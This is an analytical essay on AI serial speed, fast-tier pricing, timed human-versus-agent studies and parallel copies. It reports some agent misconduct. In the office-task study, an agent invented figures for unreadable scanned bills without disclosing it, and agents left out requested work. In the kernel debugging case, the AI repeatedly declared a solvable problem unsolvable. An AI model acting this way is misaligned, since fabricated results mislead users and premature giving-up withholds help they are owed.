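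Wani and colleagues also found that reasoning helps most with problems in which each step limits the next, such as competition mathematics and programming, and least with recalling facts. Much skilled work consists of long chains of dependent steps, so the first human-level AI will probably need a lot of reasoning. It may reach human level only at its highest effort setting, where it is slowest.

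A new model can also take longer than its predecessor even when it generates tokens just as fast. At maximum effort, Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5* lists the older model at 78 to 96 tokens a second, depending on the provider, which is close to Fable 5.1's 82 to 83. Fable 5.1 would therefore need more than one and a half times as long for the same tests.

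This correction can be too large, however, because people also think before they answer, and some of a model's reasoning tokens serve the same purpose. Only the tokens beyond what a person would need should lower the model's estimated speed. In the opening example, these extra tokens lowered the agent's multiple from 30 to 12, but their number in real skilled work is uncertain.

### How soon fast versions arrive

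Developers now offer modest speedups at or soon after a model's release. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 with a fast mode that runs at roughly 130 tokens a second, about 2.5 times the standard speed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* dates the fast version to the following day.

Astra's fast version was sometimes only slightly faster than the standard version. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 47 tokens a second for the standard version in September. In November, the fast version ran at 84 on Vercel's live traffic, but a model with the same price and release date as standard Astra ran at 79. The fast version cost twice as much as that model and was about 6% faster.

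Larger speedups have usually required specialised hardware. When a model's weights are public, hardware companies can start work as soon as it comes out. Cerebras offered Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 480 billion weights, ten days after its release and advertised a speed of 2,000 tokens a second. Taalas reached 17,000 tokens a second with Llama 3.1 8B, about 19 months after that model came out. This was Taalas's first product, and the company says later models will take two months.

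The weights of the strongest models are secret, so only their developers can arrange fast versions. OpenAI announced its partnership with Cerebras on 14 January 2026 and launched GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark four weeks later. Codex-Spark was a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, and when Willison asked both models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the full model did much better. OpenAI didn't preview its strongest model on Cerebras chips until August, seven months after announcing the partnership, and initially offered it only to selected customers.

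A competitor can also release a faster model of similar ability. Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. At their extra-high settings, Hydrogen scores 54 on the Intelligence Index and writes 224 tokens a second, while Astra scores 55 and writes 47. Hydrogen writes nearly five times as fast, but it may not finish tasks that much sooner because it may need more tokens for each one.

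If the first human-level AI follows this pattern, it will write about 50 to 100 tokens a second at release. A version two or three times as fast could follow within days, and one ten times as fast within months, if the developer has enough specialised hardware. By then, it may no longer be the strongest model. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as its most intelligent model when it previewed the 750-token service on 13 August 2026, and released GPT-6 Astra three weeks later.

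## Timed tasks: AI against people, and one model at two speeds

Researchers can measure how long a whole job takes, including waiting and time lost to mistakes, by giving people and AI agents the same tasks and timing both. Agents have usually finished in a fraction of the time people took, often with worse results. Running one model at two speeds on the same tasks shows how much of the time is spent generating tokens. When Cerebras did this in 2026, generating tokens up to 14 times as fast made the model finish its tasks 5.6 times as fast.

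### People and agents on the same office tasks

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared 48 people with four AI agents on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The tasks included checking attendance records and designing a company's web page. Three freelancers with relevant training and current experience did each task, and they could use any software they liked, including AI tools. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4. Programs checked the work at several stages of each task.

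The agents took 88.6% less time than the people, so they were 8.8 times as fast. Some failed runs may have ended early, so Wang and colleagues also compared only the tasks that both people and agents completed. On those, the agents took 88.3% less time, or 8.5 times as fast. In their summary, they call this "88.3% faster", which sounds like less than twice as fast. They also give a range of up to 96.6%, but that upper figure is the reduction in the number of actions, not in time.

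The agents averaged 34 actions per task, and the people averaged 981. These counts aren't directly comparable, because an agent can write a whole file in one action, while a person's typing counts as many actions. The agents took over three times as long per action as the people did, but they finished sooner because each action achieved more. This fits METR's explanation that agents are fast largely because they take fewer actions.

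Much of the agents' eightfold advantage came from programming. They wrote programs for nearly every task, even for designing logos and slides, while people mostly worked by hand in applications such as Excel and PowerPoint. A short script can process thousands of rows of data in moments, whatever the serial speed of the model that wrote it. A person who wrote the same script would also finish much sooner than one who edited the rows by hand, so part of the advantage comes from the choice of tools.

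### Quality and checking

The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's. In one task, an agent couldn't read the numbers on scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. In another, an agent had trouble reading the company reports it was given and searched the web for other copies, which could have contained different data.

Some of the agents' successful results were less complete than people's. Two of the three people who designed a web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, but every agent's page worked only on laptops. People also spent time on formatting, which the agents mostly ignored. The agents saved some of their time by leaving out work a client might want.

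Any time a person spends checking an agent's work also counts towards the task. About a quarter of the people in the study used AI tools. Those who used AI for individual steps worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it, while those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to checking and correcting the AI's work, and partly to these people having less expertise. Since people chose how to use AI, the comparison can't separate the two causes.

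A randomised trial avoids this problem. METR (2025) studied experienced open-source developers working on their own projects and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools were making them faster. Those tools are now well out of date, and both results measure people working with AI rather than AI working alone. But they show that producing a draft quickly doesn't guarantee that the task will be finished quickly if people still have to fix the draft.

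In a small experiment from Wang and colleagues' study, Manus failed a data analysis task because it couldn't navigate the folders of files. When a person gathered the files first, Manus completed the analysis correctly, and the job took 68.7% less time than it took a person alone. That is 3.2 times as fast as a person working alone, compared with 8.5 times for tasks that agents completed by themselves.

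If Manus did its share at the agents' average pace, the person's step took about 22% of the time a person would need for the whole job. Even with an agent that worked instantly, the job could then be done only 4.5 times as fast. The first human-level AI should need less of this help, since it could find the files itself, but people may still insist on approving its work.

### The bias from counting only successes

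Removing failed runs makes a comparison fairer in one way, because an agent that gives up after a minute hasn't done the job quickly. But like METR's comparison, it leaves out the tasks that agents find hardest, and a human-level AI might not do those at the same speed as the rest.

Suppose a person needs an hour for each of ten tasks. An agent does five of them in seven minutes each and fails the other five. A study that counts only completed tasks would find it 8.6 times as fast as the person. A later model does the first five tasks at the same speed and can also do the other five, but each of those takes it two hours of trial and error. It needs 10 hours and 35 minutes for the whole set, slightly longer than the person's 10 hours. The 8.6 figure doesn't apply to the whole set because it leaves out the tasks the first agent failed.

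But the hard tasks aren't necessarily slow. Agents failed with the scanned bills because they couldn't read images well, not because they ran out of time. A model with better vision might read the bills in seconds. The bias is probably greater for tasks that agents fail because they lose track of a long chain of reasoning, since a later model may have to think longer to succeed at them.

Failed attempts also add time, even when a later attempt succeeds. If an agent takes seven minutes per attempt, a person takes 15 minutes to check each result, and half the attempts succeed, the job takes 44 minutes on average. The agent is then only about 1.4 times as fast as a person who needs an hour. This assumes each attempt has the same chance of success, which is too optimistic when the agent lacks a necessary skill.

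Another way to reduce the bias is to fix the time and compare the quality of the results. In 2024, METR gave AI agents and human experts the same time budgets on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in machine learning. The best agents scored higher than the experts with two hours, but the experts scored higher with longer budgets. The agents reached a moderate score sooner than people did, then improved more slowly.

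Models have improved greatly since then, so RE-Bench is no longer a guide to how long agents can keep making progress. But it shows that how much faster an agent is than a person can depend on the quality of work required. An agent could produce an acceptable result ten times as fast as an expert, yet take longer than the expert to match the expert's best work. The first human-level AI might match skilled people only near the end of a long run.

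### One model at two speeds

Timed comparisons between AI and people reflect differences in skill, choice of tools and quality of work as well as serial speed. Testing the same model at two speeds removes these other differences. Er reports such a test, which Cerebras ran on 31 July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks came from GDPval, a collection of knowledge-work tasks such as writing legal briefs and engineering reports. The model worked in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at the medium reasoning setting.

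The model finished the tasks 5.6 times as fast on the Ultrafast service as on the standard one. Er reports no loss of quality. Cerebras chose the test, and it had an interest in a favourable result because it sells the hardware. Even so, the speedup is well below the 14-fold maximum increase in generation speed that OpenAI advertises.

Amdahl's law explains why the two figures differ. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in the 1960s that speeding up one part of a job leaves the time for the other parts unchanged:

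overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. With an overall speedup of 5.6 and s = 14, p is about 0.88, so generation took about 88% of the time on the standard service.

A task that originally took 100 minutes would consist of about 88 minutes of token generation and 12 minutes of other work. Generating tokens 14 times as fast cuts the 88 minutes to about six and the whole task to 18. The other work then takes up nearly two thirds of the time. Even if the model generated tokens instantly, the task would take nearly 12 minutes, so the overall speedup could not exceed about 8.7 times.

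This limit depends on how fast the model actually ran during the test. The speedup of 14 is a maximum, and if generation sped up by less, it must have accounted for more of the original time.

| Increase in generation speed | Share of original time spent generating | Overall speedup with instant generation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 times | 88% | 8.7 |
| 10 times | 91% | 11.5 |
| 8 times | 94% | 16 |
| 5.6 times | 100% | no limit |

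Strictly, the test therefore implies only that the ceiling is at least 8.7. The calculation also assumes that the model wrote about as many tokens and waited about as long in both runs. It treats 5.6 as the ratio of total times, which hides differences between tasks. A task that is almost all writing could speed up nearly 14-fold, while one with long calculations might hardly speed up at all.

The share of time spent generating tokens also depends on how much the model reasons. If it wrote three times as many tokens per task but spent no longer on other work, generation would take about 96% of the task's time at standard speed. Running generation 14 times as fast would then make the whole task about nine times as fast, and the ceiling on the task's speedup would rise to 24 times. If the first human-level AI needs very long chains of reasoning, faster chips will help it more than they helped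 GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort.

Cerebras also timed two different models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast took 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, seven times as long. Their accuracy was comparable. According to Er, the Ultrafast model generates tokens 11 times as fast as Fable 5. Because the models may have written different numbers of tokens and ran in different agents (Codex and Claude Code), we can't use Amdahl's law to work out how much of the time either model spent waiting.

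### Waiting for tools and tests

Several parts of an agent's run, such as compiling a program, querying a database or restarting a computer, take just as long when the model generates text faster. *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent’s last 18 boots* (Nakamura, 2026) adds up the time to read the prompt, the time to write, and the time for each round of work. In each round, a tool runs, and the agent reads the result and decides what to do next.

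Nakamura counts deciding what to do next separately from writing. But a language model decides mostly by generating reasoning tokens, so faster generation shortens its decisions too. Only the time spent on steps outside the model stays fixed.

Nakamura's main example is a debugging session by Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. A fault in the driver for an Intel graphics card made the login screen's software restart endlessly, according to It's FOSS's *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug*. The driver had rounded a number up instead of down, so it treated a reserved part of the card's memory as free, and the repair changed a single line.

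Finding that line took 24 debugging patches and 18 boots of the kernel, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Endures A Debug Session From Hell, 'Enormously Helped' By AI*. A debugging patch adds code that records what the program is doing. Someone then has to build the altered kernel, restart the computer and examine the record. The record determines what the next patch should look for, so the rounds have to happen one after another.

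The AI wrote much of the debugging code and analysed the results. In the commit message, the note that accompanies a change to the code, Torvalds wrote that the AI had "enormously helped" (quoted in Willison 2026). He also wrote that it had several times declared the problem unsolvable and suggested writing a report instead. Torvalds kept pushing, and the AI went on adding debugging code.

Waiting limits the speed multiple. Suppose, using invented times, that each of the 18 rounds took ten minutes to build, boot and reproduce the fault, and five minutes for the AI to study the result and write the next patch. The whole search would take four and a half hours. Generating tokens 14 times as fast would cut that to three hours and six minutes, making the search only 1.45 times as fast. A more skilled debugger that needed only nine rounds would halve the original four and a half hours without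 writing any faster.

Speed and skill are partly connected here, because a faster model can use the time it saves to think more about each test. In the same five minutes, it could generate 14 times as many tokens while considering possible causes, and perhaps choose a test that rules out more of them, which might reduce the number of boots. The benefit would depend on how much the AI could work out from the evidence it already had. Further thought wouldn't help if the missing fact was visible only after another boot.

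Torvalds's session is only one case, and the kernel is unusually awkward to test because each attempt requires a restart. The GDPval tasks sped up 5.6-fold, so most of them evidently involved far less waiting. The two cases suggest that faster generation will help a great deal with reports and analysis, but much less with work that depends on slow tests.

### Waiting for experiments and people

Researchers at OpenAI commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results the next morning. The company expects Ultrafast to let them complete several rounds within a working day. The benefit depends heavily on how much of the time the model spends writing and analysing and how much the experiments themselves take to run, but OpenAI doesn't separate the two.

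If a ten-hour batch sped up 5.6-fold, as the GDPval tasks did, it would take an hour and 47 minutes. Allowing ten minutes to review each batch and start the next, researchers could complete four rounds in an eight-hour day instead of one. But if eight of the ten hours go to training a test model and only two to generating tokens, the batch would still take more than eight hours with generation 14 times as fast. Researchers would still look at the results the next morning and complete one round a day.

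People's working hours have a similar effect. An agent that asks a question at six in the evening may have to wait until nine the next morning for an answer, and making the agent faster doesn't shorten that wait. How often this happens depends on the agent's design. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Manus stopped to check with the user more often than the other agents did. OpenAI engineers use Ultrafast to investigate failures in running systems, but they remain responsible for judging the proposed fix and deploying it.

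Faster answers can also help people work faster. Er quotes an OpenAI researcher who used to wait a couple of minutes for a task and now gets the result before having time to switch to something else. Someone who starts other work during a two-minute wait may not come back for half an hour, so cutting the wait to ten seconds can save much more than 110 seconds. This advantage disappears when the AI no longer needs a person to give it the next task.

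A human-level AI could remove some of these delays by doing the reviewing and approving itself. It could reduce the time spent on an experiment only by designing a shorter one or working out the result in advance. If an experiment takes a week whether a person or an AI runs it, the AI's multiple for the whole project will be close to one however fast it thinks.

### Code output and the pace of research

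Anthropic has reported large increases in its code output, though output is not the same as progress. *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In its October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Claude now writes 90% of the company's code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

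A METR team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, far short of a 45-fold speedup. The team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025.

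That estimate is uncertain. Mowshowitz gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the conclusion. But even the top of the range is far below 45.

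One reason for the gap is that writing code is only part of research. Richmond (2026) reports in *Anthropic Technical Expert* that Fiona Fung, who manages the teams behind two of Anthropic's products, said "Coding is no longer the bottleneck". If researchers write code faster without having more good ideas or more computing power for experiments, much of the extra code will be of little use. Some of the extra code also goes into products rather than research, and AI-written code can be longer than a person's code for the same purpose.

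Neither figure measures serial speed. An engineer who supervises 45 agents at once can produce 45 times as much code without the engineer or any agent working faster. Published speeds for Anthropic's strongest models have risen by at most about a quarter since October 2025, so faster generation can explain very little of the increase.

METR's figure measures how quickly Anthropic's models improve. Better ideas, more staff or more computing power could all raise it, even if every copy of Claude thought more slowly than before. Anthropic's safety policy uses a similar measure in its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that AI caused the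 increase.

Researchers disagree about how much of the increase AI caused. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that this extra power accounts for part of the faster progress. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about the computing power used for research, which includes many smaller experiments.

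Tadepalli illustrates the argument with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

The pace doubles if labour and compute both double, but rises by 46% if only labour doubles. To double the pace with no extra compute, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour. A 45-fold increase in labour would make progress about eight times as fast, so if the formula is roughly right, 45 times as much code can't have amounted to 45 times as much research labour.

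By the same formula, research would progress roughly 4.3 times as fast if researchers thought 14 times as fast, assuming that this counts as 14 times as much labour and that computing power stays the same. The gain may be larger, because one fast researcher doesn't have to coordinate with 13 others. It may be smaller if experiments take a long time as well as a lot of computing power, since the formula includes how much computing power researchers have but not how long they wait for each result.

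Greenblatt's formula sets no ceiling on the speed of progress, because it assumes that extra thought can always make up for some of the missing experiments. Amdahl's law assumes that the agent must carry out the same steps however fast it thinks, so there is a ceiling whenever part of the job takes a fixed time. With a thousand times as much labour and the same compute, progress under the formula is 45 times as fast. But if experiments took up a tenth of the original time and the AI couldn't shorten or skip any of them, progress could never become more than ten times as fast.

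## Prices: what faster thought costs

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI charge twice the standard price per token to run their leading models up to 2.5 times as fast. These fast tiers use the same models as the standard service. If the first human-level AI went on sale on similar terms, a fast copy could cost more per hour than a skilled person, but it might still finish the work for less.

### What companies charge for speed

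When Anthropic launched fast mode in February 2026, the fast version of Claude Opus 4.6 cost $150 per million output tokens, six times the regular price of $25. Anthropic described it as 2.5 times as fast (Willison 2026, *Claude*).

To compare offers with different speeds, suppose that the price per token rises as a power of speed:

price multiple = (speed increase)<sup>e</sup>

If the price of a token is proportional to its speed raised to the power e, doubling the speed doubles the price when e is 1 and quadruples it when e is 2. Opus 4.6 costs 6 times as much per token at 2.5 times the speed, so its e is log 6 ÷ log 2.5, or about 2.

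Later offers were cheaper. Anthropic charges $80 per million output tokens for fast Claude Fable 5.2, twice the standard $40, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same doubling for recent Opus models. OpenAI also adopted the doubled price for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). OpenAI's *Speed* describes an earlier offer in the coding agent Codex, which gave a smaller increase in speed for 2 to 2.5 times as many credits.

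| Model | Output price, standard and fast | Times as fast (maximum) | Times the price | e | Cost of one fast copy, in standard copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | $25, $150 | 2.5 | 6 | 2.0 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | credits | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.75 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | credits | 1.5 | 2 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25, $50 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.76 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | $30, $60 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.76 | 5 |
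| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20, $40 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.76 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40, $80 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.76 | 5 |

The last column compares an hour of each service. A fast copy of Opus 4.6 wrote 2.5 times as many tokens in an hour as a standard copy, and each token cost six times as much, so the hour cost 15 times as much. For the same money, a customer could run 15 standard copies, which would write six times as much text as the fast one. On current terms, a fast copy costs as much as five standard copies, which would write twice as much. Whether the standard copies could replace the fast one depends on how well the work can be divided among them.

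A job uses the same number of tokens at either speed, so the customer pays two or six times as much for the job, though five or 15 times as much per minute. At $25 per million output tokens, the 240,000 tokens in the opening example cost $6, and writing them 2.5 times as fast saves 24 of the 40 minutes. The extra charge is $30 at Opus 4.6 prices and $6 at Opus 4.8 prices, or $75 and $15 for each hour saved. An engineer with nothing else to do while waiting could easily justify paying $15 to save an hour. When nobody is waiting, even that may be wasted, and Anthropic recommends standard speed for long tasks that the model does on its own.

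### The price of the fastest tier

OpenAI charges more for Ultrafast, the service tier it runs on Cerebras chips. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6 Astra on Ultrafast at $300 per million output tokens, six times the standard $50. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast costs three times the standard price through February 2027 and six times from March.

OpenAI advertised a maximum of 14 times standard speed for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Ultrafast speeds up the Astra models as much, e is 0.68 at the full price (six times standard) and 0.42 at the introductory price (three times standard). Running one Ultrafast copy for an hour would then cost as much as running 84 standard copies for an hour at the full price, or 42 at the introductory price. If Astra ran only six times as fast, e would be 1 at the full price, and the hour would cost as much as an hour of 36 standard copies.

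Even on that less favourable assumption, a large increase in speed costs less than Anthropic's original terms would imply. If e were 2, a sixfold increase in speed would cost 36 times as much per token. Specialised hardware probably explains much of the difference, since it offers speeds that providers could not reach on ordinary chips at any price.

### Speed advertised and speed delivered

The exponents above rely on advertised maximum speeds. If customers get less speed for the same price, the real exponent is higher. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises some large customers more than 80 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol on the fast tier. That is about 1.5 times the standard speed of 54 tokens a second for twice the price, so the exponent e is about 1.7.

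In a small test, the software company WorkOS ran the same job four times on each of four OpenAI services. On priority processing, the earlier name for OpenAI's fast tier, the median run took 1,052 seconds and cost $20.36. On the standard service for developers, it took 1,544 seconds and cost $10.73. The faster service was 1.47 times as fast and cost 1.9 times as much, so e was again about 1.7. An hour of running time cost about $70 on the faster service and $25 on the standard one. WorkOS calculated the costs from published prices and measured token counts. Four runs per service are too few for a precise estimate.

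The same test showed that customers can pay very different prices for the same speed. Codex in fast mode took 1,569 seconds, about as long as the standard service for developers, but cost $29.84, nearly three times as much. Codex was slower on its standard setting, so someone who compared only the two Codex settings would see a reasonable relation between price and speed and miss the cheaper developer service.

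Two other details make fast tiers less attractive. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the speed increase applies to output tokens per second and not to the wait before the first token, so short answers gain less than long ones. Customers who switch mid-conversation also pay for the model to process the whole conversation again. With Fable 5.2, switching after 500,000 tokens costs $8 before the model writes anything, compared with 10 cents to reread the same text from the provider's stored copy at standard speed.

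### What speed costs the provider

Prices include whatever profit the provider can make, so they are an uncertain guide to what speed costs to produce. Erdil instead calculates the cost of serving a model at each speed on H100s rented at $2 an hour.

Under Steinhardt's rule, which ignores communication delays, doubling the cost makes a model four times as fast, so e is 0.5. In practice, the delays set a maximum speed, and the cost rises steeply as a provider approaches it. The provider also has to serve fewer requests at a time to reduce the data the chips exchange, so each request accounts for a larger share of the hardware cost.

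Erdil gives two set-ups for each model. In one, many requests share the hardware at a speed that balances cost against delay. In the other, the provider ignores cost and gives a single request the whole group of GPUs. The table shows the hourly cost of one copy in each case, based on a reported design for GPT-4.

| Model | Shared: tokens a second | Shared: cost per hour | Alone: tokens a second | Alone: cost per hour |
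|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $0.46 | 215 | $28 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $0.29 | 122 | $96 |
| GPT-4 | 61 | $1.00 | 106 | $920 |

With Llama 3.1 405B, doubling the speed costs over 300 times as much per hour. That figure exaggerates the cost, because a provider could fit several requests onto the same GPUs and lose only a little speed. But it shows why no single exponent can describe the whole range. Extra speed is cheap when a model runs far below its hardware's limit and extremely expensive close to that limit.

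Across the five models for which Erdil gives both speeds, the maximum speed is 1.6 to 2 times the balanced speed. A provider already running at the balanced speed therefore could not offer 2.5 times that speed on the same hardware. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both offer 2.5 times their standard speed for twice the price. Probably either their standard services run well below the balanced speed or their fast tiers use better hardware. If the first human-level AI also starts at a slow standard setting, its developer may be able to double its speed quite cheaply.

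### How much buyers value speed

Erdil also tries to work out what speed is worth to customers. The method assumes that the value of a token is proportional to its speed raised to some power, α, and that customers choose the service with the most value per dollar:

(tokens per second)<sup>α</sup> ÷ price per million tokens

Competition then pushes providers towards the speed at which going 1% faster would raise the cost by α%. Customers would pay for more speed up to that point, but beyond it the extra cost would outweigh the benefit. Erdil compared the calculated costs with 2024 market speeds and prices and found that an α of about 3 fitted best, though some of Erdil's table captions use 4.

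With an α of 3, a token that arrives twice as fast is worth eight times as much, and one that arrives 2.5 times as fast is worth nearly 16 times as much. If every customer had these preferences, everyone would buy fast modes at twice the price, and Anthropic's original sixfold price would also have been well worth paying. A customer who would get the full 2.5-fold speedup at twice the price but still prefers the standard service has an α below 0.76.

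Some customers evidently value speed even less. OpenAI takes 30% off the price of GPT-6.2 Astra for requests that can wait up to two hours, and 40% for requests that can wait up to eight. Customers get these discounts for accepting a later answer, though the model may write just as fast once it starts. Nobody would take the discounts if every customer valued quick results as much as Erdil's estimate implies.

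One possible explanation is that value does not follow a single power of speed. For someone reading a chatbot's reply, going from 5 to 10 tokens a second removes an irritating wait, but going from 50 to 100 makes little difference because the text already appears faster than they can read. The value of speed differs again for an agent working overnight, since nobody looks at its result until morning. Erdil's estimate of α also depends on calculated costs, and it is too high if the calculation makes costs rise too steeply with speed.

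The value of speed in a human-level AI would depend on what was waiting for its output. An AI designing the next experiment for a large research team could hold up many people and a lot of expensive equipment, so faster thought might be worth ten times the price. There would be no reason to pay more for speed when the same AI was filing routine reports.

### Discounts and scarce capacity

Companies sometimes change these prices without changing the hardware. Anthropic sold fast Opus 4.6 at half price until 16 February 2026, which temporarily lowered e from 2 to 1.2. OpenAI has announced that it will double the price of Ultrafast for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 March 2027. Neither change is evidence about the cost of running a model faster. The fall in Anthropic's premium from six times to twice the standard price could reflect better engineering, a smaller profit margin or both.

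The companies also limit how much fast service they sell at list prices. OpenAI said in August that it would expand access to Ultrafast as capacity grew, but it still limits direct use to organisations it has given access, according to its *Fast mode FAQ*. Even on the ordinary fast tier, OpenAI may process some requests at standard speed, and charge the standard price, if a customer's use grows too quickly. OpenAI's *Fast mode* advises customers who send more than a million input tokens a minute to increase their use by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Anthropic has a separate limit for fast mode and a waiting list for fast Opus 5.

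The list price is a more reliable guide for a customer who wants one fast copy of an AI than for a company that wants to run 100,000. If prices reflected hardware costs, moving every request to a tier that cost twice as much would require twice as much hardware for the same work. The developer of the first human-level AI may have no spare hardware, so it could ration speed or charge far more for it.

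### The hourly cost of a human-level AI

To compare a human-level AI with a skilled person, suppose it does the repair job from the opening example. The comparison relies on the following assumptions:

- The AI writes 240,000 tokens and waits 20 minutes for tests. The engineer takes eight hours.
- Standard speed is 50 tokens a second, at the low end of what leading models write at release.
- Output costs $50 per million tokens, the standard price of GPT-6 Astra.
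- Reading costs as much as writing. With Fable 5.2, an agent that rereads 100,000 stored tokens and then writes 500 new ones pays 2 cents for each.
- The fast tier is 2.5 times as fast. Ultrafast is 14 times as fast and costs six times as much.
- The engineer costs $100 an hour, including benefits and overheads. This is a round figure for a well-paid professional, not a measured average.

| Worker | Tokens a second | Cost per hour of work | Cost of the repair | Time for the repair |
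|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, standard | 50 | $18 | $24 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| AI, fast at twice the price | 125 | $90 | $48 | 52 minutes |
| AI, fast at six times the price | 125 | $270 | $144 | 52 minutes |
| AI, Ultrafast | 700 | $1,512 | $144 | 26 minutes |
| Engineer | – | $100 | $800 | 8 hours |

The AI's hourly cost applies only while it generates tokens. On Ultrafast, it costs 15 times as much per hour as the engineer, but it writes for less than six minutes, so its repair costs less than a fifth as much. If a colleague on the engineer's pay then takes seven hours to check the work, that adds $700 to either repair. The total, including checking, is $844 for the AI and $1,500 for the engineer, so the AI saves less than half the money.

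An AI agent rarely writes without a break for a whole hour. In Anthropic's example of a one-hour coding session, Opus 5 reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000, at a total cost of about 70 cents. At its standard speed of 53 tokens a second, it would write for less than five minutes of that hour. Someone using it this way could pay for a much faster tier and hardly notice the cost.

The first human-level AI could be much more expensive than these figures suggest. If each token cost ten times as much and the repair took ten times as many tokens, the repair would cost 100 times as much. At standard speed, it would cost $2,400 and take 13 hours and 40 minutes, so the engineer would be cheaper and faster. The fast tier would cost twice as much, $4,800, and finish more than two hours before the engineer. Ultrafast would cost $14,400 and finish in 77 minutes. Compared with using the engineer, the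 customer would pay about $2,000 for each hour saved, which might be worthwhile during a serious failure at a bank but not for an ordinary repair.

That price might fall quickly. OpenAI reports that its small model GPT-5.6 Luna performs about as well as leading models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task. If the cost of a human-level AI fell as quickly, the $14,400 repair would cost about $860 a year later, close to the engineer's $800.

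The developer could use the system before it was cheap enough to sell, and would pay for hardware rather than the list price. If the model needed as many GPUs as GPT-4 does in Erdil's fastest set-up, giving one copy its own hardware would cost $920 an hour. That is about nine times the engineer's assumed pay, but a large company could afford it for a few urgent problems. However, a developer with 100,000 such GPUs could run about 213,000 copies at the shared speed but only about 217 with their own hardware, and each of those would be just 1.7 times as fast. It would probably reserve the fastest copies for work that was delaying everything else.

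## Copies against speed: theory and experiments on parallel work

The developer of the first human-level AI could probably run many copies at ordinary speed for the price of one fast copy. How well they would replace the fast copy depends on how much of the work has to be done in sequence.

Suppose that 60,000 of the 240,000 tokens in the opening example form a chain in which each step depends on the last, and that any copy could write the other 180,000 at any time. A hundred ordinary copies could write those 180,000 tokens in 18 seconds, but the chain would still take ten minutes. The team would finish only about four times as fast as one ordinary copy, whereas the fast copy would finish a hundred times as fast. By Amdahl's law, a thousand ordinary copies would do hardly any better than a hundred.

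### A search by 950 agents

Some work has almost no such chain. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that copies of Claude had searched DNA databases and found a set of enzymes resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) reports that about 950 agents took part in the search, which lasted 21 hours. The finding may not be new, since a University of Copenhagen scientist said it matched work his team had been sharing with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

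The search of the DNA database took nearly 20,000 agent-hours, or about 2.3 years for one copy working at the same pace without a break. A database is easy to divide because an agent reading one stretch of DNA rarely needs to know what another agent has found elsewhere, so 950 copies running at normal speed could do almost as well as one copy running 950 times as fast.

The next stage is harder to divide. Anthropic doesn't yet know what the enzymes do. Finding out will take laboratory experiments, and researchers will often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

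### Problems that resist division

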